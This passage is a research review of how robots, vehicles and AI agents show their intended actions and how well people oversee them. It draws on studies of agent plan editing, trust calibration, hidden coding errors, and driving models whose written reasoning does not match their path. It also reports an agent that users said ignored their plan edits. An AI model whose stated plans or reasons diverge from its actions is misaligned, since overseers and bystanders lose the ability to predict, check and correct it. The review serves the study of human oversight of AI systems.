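Some displays show the robot's whole planned movement. Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2017), in *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*, asked 32 people to judge whether a robot arm would hit any of the blocks on a table. Each person judged the same 14 movements in three conditions. In one, a headset drew the arm's future positions over the real table. In another, a monitor showed those positions in a 3D model that people could rotate with a mouse. In the third, people had no display, so they watched the arm move and pressed a button to stop it if they expected a collision.

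People were right 76% of the time with the headset, 66% with the monitor and 60% with no display. The headset was significantly better than both alternatives, but the monitor was not significantly better than no display. People always did the task without a display first, so practice may have helped them in the other two conditions. The comparison between headset and monitor is fairer because the researchers alternated their order. Judgements took 12.0 seconds on average with the headset and 19.4 with the monitor, a reduction of 38%. The abstract gives the reduction as 62%, but that is roughly the headset time as a percentage of the monitor time.

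The drawings came from the robot's computed plan, so they showed what the arm was going to do. People wearing the headset still misjudged about one movement in four. Evidently, people can know a machine's plan without knowing what it will lead to. Similarly, someone could read an agent's accurate list of steps and not notice that the third step will overwrite their work.

In *Communicating Robot Motion Intent with Augmented Reality*, Walker, Hedayati and colleagues (2018) used a headset to show people where a drone would fly next. According to Wei's seminar slides, participants strung beads for eight minutes at workstations they shared with the drone. One design drew the flight path, with timers showing when the drone would reach and leave each stop. Another showed an arrow moving ahead of the drone along its path, and a third made the drone look like a giant eyeball facing its next destination.

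According to a summary in *Visualizing Robot Intent for Object Handovers with Augmented Reality* (2021), people worked more efficiently with these displays than when they could see only which way the drone was facing. The path with timers worked best and was the most popular, according to an interview republished in VRROOM's *AR Makes Robots Better Co-Workers*. The eyeball made one participant think of killer robots. The team had also tried virtual walls around the drone's future path, but dropped them because they cluttered people's view.

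Headsets are inconvenient, and most robots in this research give their own signals. *How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent* (Pascher, Schneegass and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 77 papers and found 172 separate signals. The robot itself gave 114 of them, devices people wore or held gave 50, and displays elsewhere in the room gave eight. In one of the studies it summarises, people found an arrow projected on the floor easier to understand than flashing lights. In another, a robotic forklift projected its path, and people could choose safer routes around it. But small screens showing which bin a robot would reach into next did not significantly reduce clashes with the person using the same bins.

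About 61% of the signals in the review pointed to a place or direction in the real surroundings, whereas vehicle displays mostly use text, symbols and sounds that do not. People can tell whether a path shown on the floor concerns them by seeing whether they are standing on it. This could prevent some of the confusion that arises when a car signals to one pedestrian and another thinks the signal is for them.

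### Reaching through clutter

Legible movement can show early what a robot arm is reaching for, but researchers have mostly tested it with just a few objects on the table. *Through the Clutter* (Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues, 2024) compared a table holding five objects in a row with one holding 20, some bunched together. Forty people watched real robot arms reach for an object. The arms stopped on the way so that participants could guess which object it was.

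The researchers tested an established method for planning legible movements and a new one that steers the arm away from other objects. With five objects on the table, people guessed about equally well with both methods. With 20, their guesses were significantly further from the right object with both methods, but they guessed significantly better with the new method than with the old one.

Guessing is harder with 20 objects partly because there are more wrong answers, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of objects from the effect of how closely they stood together. Both matter in the legibility formula, because every extra object is another possible goal and a reach towards one object is hardly a detour on the way to its neighbour. The arm can do little to show which of two neighbouring objects it is reaching for until it is close. A spoken or written name could identify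 the object immediately if the person knows which object it refers to.

Participants also disagreed about how the arm should move. Many asked for smoother or straighter movements, and some disliked how the established method made the arm hover before dropping onto its target. The hovering was supposed to make the target clearer.

### How robots compare with traffic

The two settings differ in several ways that affect what a display can do.

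| | Cars and pedestrians | Robots and people nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 48 km/h in the Leeds simulator | 1.2 km/h in Goyal and colleagues' corridor |
| Distance when the signal appears | About 31 to 56 metres at Leeds | 4 metres in Hart and colleagues' corridor |
| Repeated contact | Usually a different car each time | Often the same robot, many times |
| Training | Little or none for a passer-by | An employer can provide it |
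| Person's role | Mostly bystander | Bystander, supervisor or partner |

Robots' low speed gives people less extra time than one might expect, because robots signal at such short range. At the speeds in Goyal and colleagues' corridor, a person and a robot approaching each other cover four metres in just under three seconds. The car in the Leeds failure trials took about as long to arrive after its false signal. But most of the closing speed in the corridor is the person's own, so they can gain time by standing still, which doesn't help a pedestrian who has stepped in front of a car.

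The person's role affects what the display needs to show. In Pascher and colleagues' review, 47 of the 77 papers covered people supervising a robot and ready to intervene, 18 covered partners in a shared task, 17 covered bystanders, and six covered people doing their own work beside the robot. A bystander needs to know only whether the robot will get in the way, but a supervisor also has to judge whether the planned action is a mistake, as in the test with the arm and the blocks. Someone who approves an AI agent's next step has to make much the same judgment.

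Several findings from vehicle research also appear in experiments with robots. Words take less learning than lights, and a truthful example can teach people an unfamiliar signal. People's ratings of robots also diverge from their behaviour around them. In the clearest case, distracted people moved more smoothly around a legible robot but didn't rate it any higher.

The sceptics' argument that movement is usually enough applies less well to robots than to cars. A car has to slow down before it stops, and people know what braking looks like. Pagliarani and colleagues point out that a robot's hesitation might mean that it is being cautious, giving way, changing its plan or failing. They still warn against using signals to make up for behaviour that people cannot understand. The corridor results support their view that people should be able to predict a robot mainly from its movement, but people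 can tell very little from an arm that has not yet moved or is reaching into a crowded tray.

It is unclear whether overreliance would recur. The Leeds participants stepped out after a run of truthful signals, but people who watched the contradictory clips of the four-legged robot had seen no such run beforehand. Someone who works beside the same robot for months will see far more true signals than the Leeds participants did, but may also learn when the robot tends to go wrong. These experiments were too short to show which would affect reliance more.

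## Studies of people working with software agents that show their plans

Someone reading an AI agent's plan usually can't check it against visible movement, the way a pedestrian can watch whether a car brakes. An agent about to overwrite a file looks the same as one about to leave it alone, and the overwrite may take a fraction of a second.

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser agent whose developers label each type of action by how reversible it is. Scrolling a page is harmless, uploading a file is irreversible, and clicking a button could be either. The agent asks the user's permission before an irreversible action. When an action could be either, a separate language model decides whether it needs permission.

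Plans are longer than a car's signal, and later steps depend on how earlier ones turn out. Magentic-UI typically wrote two-step plans in most of its benchmark tests, but some plans had as many as nine steps. On one set of browser puzzles, it had to replan in about half the tasks. A plan that was accurate when the user read it may therefore be out of date a few steps later.

Unlike a pedestrian, someone reading an agent's plan can often change it. Magentic-UI lets the user rewrite, add or delete steps, and starts work only when the user accepts the plan. This should make a misleading plan less dangerous if people notice what is wrong with it.

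### Six tasks with an imperfect assistant

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people use this control. Its 248 participants worked on six everyday tasks with an AI agent. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, a weak model by today's standards, and acted only in a simulation, so nobody could lose real money.

For each task, the agent wrote a numbered plan and then converted each main step into one action. The researchers separately varied whether people were involved in planning and in execution, which gave four groups of 60 to 64 people: planning only, execution only, both and neither. People involved in planning could rewrite, add, delete or split steps before the agent started acting. People involved in execution saw each action before it happened and could approve it, comment on it or replace it.

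Three of the tasks came with a flawed plan and three with a correct one. The table shows how often each group got the right result.

| Task | Agent's plan | No involvement | Planning only | Execution only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | Flawed | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Television repair | Flawed | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
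| Setting alarms | Correct | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Booking flights | Correct | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

On average, involvement made no significant difference, but it had significant effects in three of the tasks. Editing the plan helped a little with the currency trades. It was harmful in the alarm task, where the agent's plan was already correct and some people made it worse. In the trip task, the plan was correct but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who supervised the actions could correct this, and they succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 6% for people with no involvement.

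The currency task shows how a sensible-looking plan can fail. The user wants to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and also to sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The agent's plan has two main steps, logging in to the account and conducting the foreign exchange transactions. The second step includes smaller steps for both trades, with the right amounts. But the agent converts each main step into a single action, so it logs in, buys the euros and never sells the dollars.

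To fix this, the user had to split the second main step in two. The interface had a button for splitting steps, and the tutorial explained the rule, but few people who could edit the plan ended up with both trades. People who could only supervise the execution never succeeded. Even if they noticed that the second trade was missing, they could not add an action after the planning stage.

Every line of this plan describes something the user wants, so a reader can find the flaw only by knowing how the agent turns a plan into actions. The people who misjudged the robot arm's planned path had a similar problem.

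### Trust in plausible plans

He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. They counted trust as calibrated if a participant trusted a flawless plan or distrusted a flawed one. Every group scored 50% or 51%. Someone who trusted all six of the agent's original plans would also have scored 50%, because half of them were flawed.

The figures are clearest for the two groups that could not edit the plans, because everyone in them judged the same plans. On average, they trusted correct and flawed plans equally often, 87% of the time, so their trust was almost no guide to a plan's quality.

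He and colleagues suggest that people trusted the flawed plans because the plans looked plausible. They had a clear, logical structure and covered most of what the user had asked for. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)." This explanation is likely, but the study didn't compare plausible plans with less plausible ones.

Involving people in planning did not improve their calibration in any task, although the researchers had expected it to make them more critical, since editing a plan is a bit like looking for errors in a computer program. In the alarm task, people who could edit the plan were significantly worse calibrated than those who could not. Supervising the actions did not improve people's calibration about the final outcome either, which was about 65% with or without supervision.

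The calibration score has a weakness because it depends on the quality of the plan rather than on whether the agent succeeded. The credit card plan was flawed, so trusting it counted as a mistake, even though the agent succeeded 78% of the time without help. Trusting the trip plan counted as correct, even though the agent nearly always failed. The currency task avoids this problem because its original plan never worked. In the two groups that could not edit that plan, between 80% and 89% of people trusted it.

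After seeing what the agent had done, just over half of the people in those groups still trusted the outcome of the currency task. Seeing the actions evidently made some people more sceptical than reading the plan had, but by then the agent had already made a trade.

The study can't show whether people are more careful when more is at stake. The three tasks with flawed plans were also the three that pilot participants had considered riskier, so the effects of risk and plan quality can't be separated.

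Editing plans also made the tasks more mentally demanding and frustrating, and put people under more time pressure. Supervising the execution took more effort. People who took part in planning or execution were less confident in that stage. Lower confidence would be useful if it applied mainly to the flawed plans, but there is no sign of this in the calibration scores. A general questionnaire about trust in the agent found no significant differences.

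### Plans that people can work through

*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used plans that are easier to check. Thirty people read plans for a robot that uses two grippers to carry balls between rooms. A careful reader can follow the robot and the balls through each step and see whether each ball ends up in the right room.

Some plans came from a classical planner, a search program that always found a correct solution. Others came from GPT-4o, an older language model, and half of those were wrong. People trusted the classical planner more, even before they learned whether its plan was correct (5.7 out of 7, compared with 4.0 for GPT-4o). This suggests that people can adjust their trust to a planner's quality when they can check its plans, although feedback on earlier plans probably helped.

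Each person accepted or rejected two plans under each condition. They got an average of 1.52 out of two right when they saw only the language model's plans, and significantly more, 1.76, when they also saw explanations. Trust hardly changed. But the explanations told people whether the plan was correct, and what was wrong with it if not, before they decided, so much of the improvement came from the experiment's design. The researchers also wrote the explanations themselves, and an agent that has made a mistake in its plan may not be able to explain the mistake.

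In another condition, people chose a line of the plan and the language model rewrote the plan from that line on. Average trust afterwards was 4.45, compared with 3.85 without rewriting, but people judged slightly fewer plans correctly (an average of 1.38 out of two). Chen and colleagues suggest that people may assume a revised plan is a corrected one, although the same model wrote both.

Neither difference was statistically significant, and the trust comparison was uneven. People in the condition without rewriting had just learned whether the plan was right, and half the time it was wrong. People in the rewriting condition had seen only a new plan. The result is a reason to test whether revision creates false confidence, but it doesn't establish that it does.

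### Editing plans in spreadsheets, documents and browsers

In co-planning, a user and an agent work out a plan together. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 software developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that the developers oversaw coding agents in four ways: setting controls beforehand, co-planning, monitoring the agent as it worked and reviewing the result.

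People seem to value being able to edit an agent's plan even if they rarely do it. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), 24 people used a spreadsheet agent with and without a planning mode. Only ten changed the first plan in any way, and only two edited it directly, although 14 praised being able to. Participants preferred the planning mode on most measures, but their finished spreadsheets differed little between the two modes. All the researchers work at Microsoft, which has since released the planning mode.

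People stated an average of 4.1 requirements when answering the agent's questions, but only 0.7 after reading its plan. The agent could ask these questions before proposing a plan if anything was unclear, such as what period a budget should cover. To answer a question, people have to give a particular piece of information, whereas they can approve a plan with one click, without having to work out whether anything is missing.

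*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) is a system that puts an agent's plan inside a document, where the user can edit the steps, run them one at a time or take some over. Sixteen researchers tried it on questions from their own projects and edited only about a third of the steps. They found Cocoa easier to steer than an ordinary chat assistant (a median rating of 4 out of 5, compared with 3), but not significantly easier to use or more useful.

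Running Cocoa one step at a time gave participants intermediate results to check. For example, they could remove irrelevant papers from the search results before the agent summarised them. They could therefore judge the agent partly by what it had done, as a pedestrian judges a car by its braking. Seven of the participants then used Cocoa for a week and kept more of the steps for themselves, especially those that involved strategy or original ideas.

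Twelve people tested Magentic-UI by running three tasks at once, such as ordering a pizza and collecting recipes. They often edited the agent's plans, usually to add their own preferences. Four said the agent followed its plans faithfully, but three complained that it ignored their changes. An editable plan can therefore mislead users into assuming that their edits have taken effect, which a car's display cannot do.

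Editing probably helps most when the editor knows something the agent doesn't. Mozannar and colleagues also tested Magentic-UI with a language model playing the user. When this simulated user had a human-written solution to each task, and could comment on the plan and help along the way, the agent's success rate rose from 30% to 52%. Participants in the study by He and colleagues had no such advantage in the alarm task, where the agent had already planned everything correctly.

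### Errors with no visible sign

Intermediate results are useful only if errors show up in them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people working with a coding agent. The experiment concerned finished code rather than plans, but it shows how people behave when they see nothing that contradicts the agent.

In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they failed to fix the error in 43 of 71 tasks. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. When the code failed the checks and a comment pointed out the problem, people readily identified the faulty code. Experienced programmers found more of the hidden errors, but people who often used AI agents did not.

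A visible failure seems to make people more careful only briefly. They fixed the hidden error in 12 of 24 tasks that came right after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The samples are small, but the result fits the Leeds simulator study, in which people's trust mostly recovered by the next approach.

Showing more of an agent's steps may not resolve the difficulties people have in checking its work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent that operates a computer. The difficulties identified include the agent's built-in assumptions and users' changing ideas of what counts as correct.

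None of these experiments measured whether a plan helps people predict the agent's next action. He and colleagues came closest by asking people whether a plan would lead to the right outcome, but someone could answer that correctly without knowing which file the agent will open next. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) asked people to predict an agent's next five moves in a simple grid world, but people based their predictions on the agent's earlier moves, and the agents followed fixed scripts. A test like the one with the four-legged robot, in which people choose the next action from a list, would be easy to run with a software agent's plan.

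### Colleagues who share the workspace

Almost all of this evidence concerns the person who gave the agent its task. That person knows what the agent is trying to achieve, may have answered its questions and can usually refuse the plan. A colleague working in the same document is a bystander, like the pedestrian, and may have none of these advantages.

A colleague also needs to know exactly which text the agent will change and when, but a plan written for the user may leave out both details.

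Very little research covers several people working with the same agents. Several people can work in a Cocoa document at once, but the participants in both of its studies worked individually. Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek describe *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents* (2025) as, to their knowledge, the first study of several people working with several shared agents in one document. Thirty people in 14 teams used the paper's system for a week on their own writing projects or an essay.

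Everyone on a team could see, use and change all of the team's agents, but people treated an agent as belonging to whoever had created it. They updated agents only 11 times, and the agent's creator made ten of those updates. People took about two minutes on average to accept suggestions they had requested themselves, but about an hour to accept ones a teammate had requested. Part of the delay was due to teammates working at different times.

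The study doesn't show whether colleagues could anticipate what an agent would do. Its agents left comments that a person could accept or ignore and never changed the text directly, so nobody had to move their work out of an agent's way. Most agent tasks also ran only when somebody started them, and only seven of the 67 that teams created had an automatic trigger.

Having agents comment instead of edit avoids much of the problem, because a colleague can read the suggestion before anything changes. But it also gives people more to read. The agents left 376 comments during these tasks, and people who felt overwhelmed ignored some of them.

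## Whether driving models do what they say

A language model can contribute to a vehicle's display in two ways. It can design the lights or gestures for a message that somebody else has chosen, though a poor design may leave people confused about a true message. It can also write the message itself, which may not match what the vehicle does.

### Designing a signal for a fixed message

Xia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Automating eHMI Action Design with LLMs for Automated Vehicle Communication*, tested the first arrangement. They chose eight messages, such as a warning that the vehicle was about to start moving, and four types of display: robotic eyes, a robotic arm, a face on a screen and a bar of 15 lights. Four language models received each message with a description of the scene and instructions for controlling the display. Each returned a sequence of movements or lights, which the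 researchers turned into video clips. Two human experts did the same task.

Forty people each watched 80 of the 320 clips and rated from 1 to 5 how consistently the display expressed the message. The experts' designs averaged 2.77 and those by OpenAI's o1 averaged 2.73, which was not a significant difference. Designs by the other three models averaged between 2.40 and 2.56. All four models are old by today's standards.

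The best model did about as well as the experts, but neither did well, since both averaged below the midpoint of the scale. The raters also knew the intended message, whereas a pedestrian would have to work it out.

In a follow-up, *SEE2REFINE*, Xia, Gui and colleagues (2026) had a second model watch and rate the clips, then trained a small language model on those ratings. Eighteen people rated the results for eyes and light bars, and gave the trained model average ratings almost 8% higher than the untrained version. Three larger commercial models still scored higher than the trained model.

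The model that rated the clips also guessed each message before seeing it. Training barely improved these guesses. Their similarity to the intended message rose from 0.36 to 0.37 for the light bar and stayed at about 0.43 for the eyes. The training seems to have produced signals that fit a message the viewer already knows, without making the message much easier to guess.

In both studies, the message was set before the display was designed. If the message comes from the vehicle's plan, using a language model to design the display does not affect whether the message is true, although people may still misread it.

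### How a driving model produces text and a path

A driving model also generates the message about its intended action. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) describes this process in Alpamayo, a family of Nvidia driving models. One part converts the camera images into a form that a language model can process, a second writes text about what the vehicle should do and why, and a third then generates the path. In Alpamayo 1.5, the path covers the next 6.4 seconds, according to *Drive the Thoughts* (2026).

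The model produces the text before the path, but the part that generates the path also receives image information, so it can base the manoeuvre on the text, the images or both.

Other models connect text and path differently. AutoVLA writes the text and then the path as one continuous sequence. ORION first answers three questions, about the scene, the important objects and what to do (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, *VLADriveBench*, 2026). It then condenses the images and its answers into an internal signal, from which it generates the path. OneVL generates the path from internal signals that exist before the text, and a separate component writes the text. Editing OneVL's text therefore cannot change its path, so any agreement between them must have a common cause.

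### Stated actions in rare situations

A model's text and path tend to agree in easy scenes anyway, so Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 less common scenarios over two years for *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*. The dataset, KITScenes LongTail, includes road closures, accidents, bad weather and overtaking at high speed.

They used software to identify four steering and acceleration actions in each model's text and compared them with the actions in its path. They tested ten models, some built for driving and others for robotics or general use. The table shows six of the ten.

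| Model | All stated actions carried out | Average share carried out | Driving score, model's own path | Driving score, text executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 50% | 67% | 3.65 | 4.01 |
| OneVL | 39% | 77% | 3.91 | 4.42 |
| AutoVLA | 29% | 59% | 3.13 | 3.90 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16% | 61% | 4.69 | 4.30 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 14% | 56% | 5.06 | 4.69 |
| Molmo2-ER | 3% | 50% | 2.15 | 3.49 |

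The first column is a strict test because a single mismatch among four actions counts as a failure. A model that carried out each action 61% of the time, independently of the others, would carry out all four only 14% of the time, which is close to the 16% for Alpamayo 1.5. An onlooker usually cares about one action, such as braking, so the second column is a better measure of how useful the text is to them. Even so, the ten models carried out only 50% to 77% of their stated actions on average, and some of those matches would have happened by chance.

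Errors in reading the models' text probably don't explain most of the mismatches. In a test, Wagner and colleagues' software correctly classified about 95% of reworded descriptions of driving actions. The general-purpose models also carried out all their stated actions in only 21% to 42% of scenarios when they wrote in Spanish or Chinese.

The researchers then tested whether the text or the path was the better choice. They extracted the actions from the text and used a simple model of how a car moves to turn them into a path, which they scored from 0 for a crash to 10 for driving like an expert. Following the text instead of the model's original path raised the average score for eight of the ten models. When the text and path disagreed and their scores differed, the text scored higher 86% of the time for AutoVLA and 80% for OneVL.

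The two exceptions were Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2, which also drove best. Their text won only 46% and 38% of these comparisons, respectively. They often failed to do what they had written, but on average this improved their driving.

The scores have limits. Other traffic did not react to the car. Most models scored around 4, the score for a safe path that ignores the navigation instruction. Even an expert's actions scored only 5.93 when the researchers executed them with the same simple model.

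Better text also doesn't help a pedestrian if the vehicle doesn't do what the text describes. Suppose a model writes that the vehicle will slow down for roadworks, but the vehicle keeps its speed. A pedestrian who reads the text has little reason to doubt it, because slowing down is the sensible choice. The flawed plans in the study by He and colleagues were hard to spot for much the same reason.

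Wagner and colleagues also hid the text from the part of the model that generates the path, or stopped the model from writing it. This changed the driving scores of four models by at most 0.16 points. Turning the Alpamayo models' text into nonsense lowered their scores only moderately. But a car can switch from one acceptable manoeuvre to another and get the same score, so measuring the text's influence requires comparing the paths.

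### Editing the text and the scene

A team at KAIST, a South Korean university, made that comparison in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They tested AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo 1.5 and the earlier Alpamayo-R1.

In the first test, the researchers changed a model's text but not the images, then had the model generate a new path. For example, if the model had written that it would move right around a stopped truck, they might change "right" to "left". In other cases they negated the decision, substituted one from another scene, replaced the text with meaningless filler, or deleted it.

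Even a harmless change of wording can shift the path a little. The researchers therefore also gave each model a paraphrase of its own text and subtracted the shift that this caused:

effect of an edit = shift after the edit − shift after the paraphrase

The table gives the shift in metres, measured as the average distance between matching points on the original and new paths. For comparison, the last column shows the shift when the researchers blanked the cameras.

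| Model | Text deleted | Filler | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision from another scene | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | 0.19 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 3.28 |

ORION's figures come from a different set of recordings, so small differences between models mean little, but the overall patterns clearly differ. AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to losing their text than to most changes in its meaning. With Alpamayo 1.5, by contrast, deleting the text had almost the same effect as paraphrasing it, but changing the decision in the text moved the path by about half a metre or more.

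A likely explanation is that the images already give Alpamayo 1.5 most of the information in its text. It can plan a path without the text, but incorrect text shifts the path away from where the images alone would put it. This would also explain why hiding the text barely affected its driving score.

The KAIST team describes the link between text and path as weak because even the largest effect was less than a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. That is a demanding comparison, since a car with blank cameras has no view of the road. Rewriting Alpamayo 1.5's decision moved the end of its path about 2.1 metres more than a paraphrase did, a difference that could matter a great deal to a pedestrian at a crossing.

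In the second test, the researchers edited the images and let the model write new text. They erased an object the model had named as a reason for its action, such as a stopped truck, along with its shadow and reflections. The new text never treated the erased object as still present, so it did respond to the scene. But the path did not always follow the new text. In one example, Alpamayo 1.5 changed its stated manoeuvre from moving right to moving left, while its path stayed almost the same. The paper gives no count of such cases.

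### What a stated direction is worth to an onlooker

The third test changed neither the text nor the images. The researchers selected scenes in which a model's text included a plan to move left or right, then checked which side the model's path ended on. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes, but Alpamayo 1.5's did so in only 71 of 155.

A likelihood ratio shows how much such a statement should change an onlooker's expectation. For a statement that the car will go left, it is

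likelihood ratio = P("left" stated | car goes left) ÷ P("left" stated | car goes right)

The onlooker multiplies the odds that the car will go left by this ratio. A ratio of 1 means the statement provides no evidence. The study does not give separate error rates for left and right, but if they are equal, the ratio is the number of correct statements divided by the number of wrong ones. That gives 187 ÷ 15, or about 12.5, for AutoVLA, and 71 ÷ 84, or about 0.85, for Alpamayo 1.5.

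The last two columns show how likely an onlooker should think a left turn or shift is after the model states "left", if they thought it 50% or 80% likely beforehand.

| Model and recordings | Direction followed | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 50% | Starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 12.5 | 93% | 98% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 8.3 | 89% | 97% |
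| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 0.95 | 49% | 79% |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 0.85 | 46% | 77% |

The sample is too small to conclude from Alpamayo 1.5's ratio of 0.85 that an onlooker should lean slightly towards the opposite of what it states. Allowing for sampling error, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.2. The equivalent range for AutoVLA is about 7 to 21, so its statements are clearly informative.

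The low ratios for the Alpamayo models may be partly due to how the researchers measured direction. Their examples from Alpamayo 1.5 include small shifts around an obstacle. If the road bends right, a car can move left within its lane and still end up to the right of where it started. Measuring the path relative to the lane would be fairer. AutoVLA's statements probably concerned larger movements, since its "left" and "right" paths typically ended about seven metres apart, compared with one centimetre for Alpamayo 1.5.

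AutoVLA's high ratio is also surprising because changing the meaning of its text had little effect on its path. One possible reason is that AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, such as to turn left, which could produce both the statement and the path. The two might then agree without one causing the other.

Pedestrians usually care more about braking than about direction. A similar ratio for braking can be calculated from counts that Nguyen and colleagues published for cars moving at 2 to 4 metres per second in a simulator. When ORION's path slowed down, its text had called for slowing in 181 of 212 cases. When its path sped up, the text had called for slowing in only 20 of 1,377. The text was therefore about 59 times as likely to call for slowing when the path slowed down as when it sped up, which would make "slowing" a very informative statement. This figure is rough because many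 cases came from the same drives and because it excludes those in which the car held its speed.

The same calculation is impossible for Alpamayo 1.5 because, at these speeds, the researchers classified its path as holding a steady speed in all but one of 2,125 cases, regardless of its text. Their method mostly treated a commanded change of less than 10% as steady, so they may have missed gentle braking.

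Some of Alpamayo's mismatches are also fairly harmless. As the car approached a crossing pedestrian, agreement between Alpamayo 1.5's text and path fell from 94% to 47%. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the car had braked early and was already moving very slowly while its text still called for it to slow down. A pedestrian who relied on the late text would not have stepped in front of a fast car.

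### Does the text shape the path?

Two benchmarks reach opposite conclusions about whether Alpamayo 1.5's text influences its path. *CausalDriveBench* describes the text as having no influence, while Nguyen and colleagues find that it has a strong influence.

The finding of no influence comes from a single scene, in which a car accelerates through a green light. The researchers replaced the model's text with five alternatives, including one that called for an emergency stop because the light had turned red and two that called for turns. Alpamayo 1.5's path did not change, even when the researchers also hid the images and the car's previous movements. Another model, OpenREAD, responded to the new text only without the images.

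A result from one scene shows that a model can ignore its text, but not that it usually does. It is also odd that the text made no difference when the model had no other information. The replacement text may not have reached the part of the model that generates the path.

A larger test in *CausalDriveBench* also suggests that language has some influence. It used 1,000 prompts that described changes to the scene, and Alpamayo 1.5's path stayed essentially the same in only 34% of them. However, most of these prompts also asked about a different period of time, which could itself have changed the path.

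Nguyen and colleagues at Uber tested driving models on simulated roads. They first replaced each model's text with an exact copy and confirmed that this did not change the path. Then, while Alpamayo 1.5 drove along an empty road, they replaced its text with a sentence about stopping for a pedestrian or a stationary car. This shortened the distance the model planned to cover in the next two seconds by 0.35 metres for the pedestrian and 0.39 metres for the car.

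These changes are small, but they add up if the false text continues. After 5.9 seconds with the sentence about a stationary car, the vehicle was 20 metres behind where it would otherwise have been.

The researchers also tested the more dangerous error by putting a real obstacle on the simulated road and giving the model text stating that the road was clear. The car always stopped without this text, but with it the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the centre in three out of four. It still stopped every time for a stationary car that blocked the lane. The text seems to have more influence when the images are less conclusive.

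ORION's text and path agreed more often overall than Alpamayo's, but the agreement had little to do with what the text meant. Text about a pedestrian blocking the lane made the simulated car drive faster, at 8.2 metres per second instead of 6.5. A passage that made ORION brake had just as much effect after the researchers shuffled its words into nonsense, and repeating the word "depicts" made ORION brake even more.

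The methods differ in ways that explain much of the disagreement about Alpamayo 1.5:

| Study | Setting | Change to the text | Result for Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CausalDriveBench* | One real scene with a green light | Five contrary texts | No change in the path |
| Wagner and colleagues | Rare real scenarios | Text hidden | Driving score rose by 0.12 |
| The KAIST team | 349 real driving events | Decision changed, with a paraphrase for comparison | Path moved by 0.48 to 0.64 metres |
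| Nguyen and colleagues | Simulated roads | False text inserted repeatedly | Car up to 20 metres behind after 5.9 seconds |

The simulator probably exaggerates the effect, because Alpamayo learned from real camera images and may process simulated ones less well, relying more on its text. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the size of their effects as an upper limit. But the KAIST results come from real recordings in the model's normal input format, and they also show that changing the text's meaning changes the path. Together, the two studies are better evidence than a single scene. Alpamayo 1.5's text does influence its path, although the images usually matter more.

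Alpamayo 1.5's text can change its path without describing where the path goes, so the text is not a reliable announcement of what the model will do. A stronger link between the text and the path can also carry mistakes from the text into the driving. On one simulated suburban road, the model wrote about speed bumps and animals that were not there and got stuck in all four trials. When the researchers replaced its text with an instruction to accelerate, it finished the route every time.

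### From research models to a display

These are research models, and none of the studies comparing their text with their paths showed the text to pedestrians. The results indicate how often an announcement copied from the text might be wrong, but not whether people would notice, understand or act on it.

AutoVLA's statements about direction were wrong in about one of every 13 scenes. Regular users could notice errors this frequent but might still rely on the display most of the time. A run of true statements could then lead some of them to follow a false one, as happened with signals in the Leeds experiment, although people might treat a statement about direction differently from a signal that the car will yield.

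Alpamayo's text would also need some editing before it could be displayed. A full sentence about a truck blocking the lane is hard to read on an approaching car. Nguyen and colleagues note that the text can switch between turning left and turning right from one step to the next. Showing every version would confuse people, but waiting for the text to settle would delay the signal and make it less useful.

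Unlike a pedestrian, the vehicle can compare its text with its planned path before it starts to move. *Drive the Thoughts* tests monitors that make this comparison while the model is running, using 150 pairs of texts and paths from Alpamayo 1.5.

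## Ways of making a driving model's statement match its action

Engineers can reduce mismatches between a driving model's statements and its path by checking each statement against the path while the model is running, rewarding the model during training when the two agree, or building the model so that the statement determines the path. Researchers have tested all three methods on recorded or simulated driving, but not with pedestrians reading the statements.

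### Checking each statement against the path

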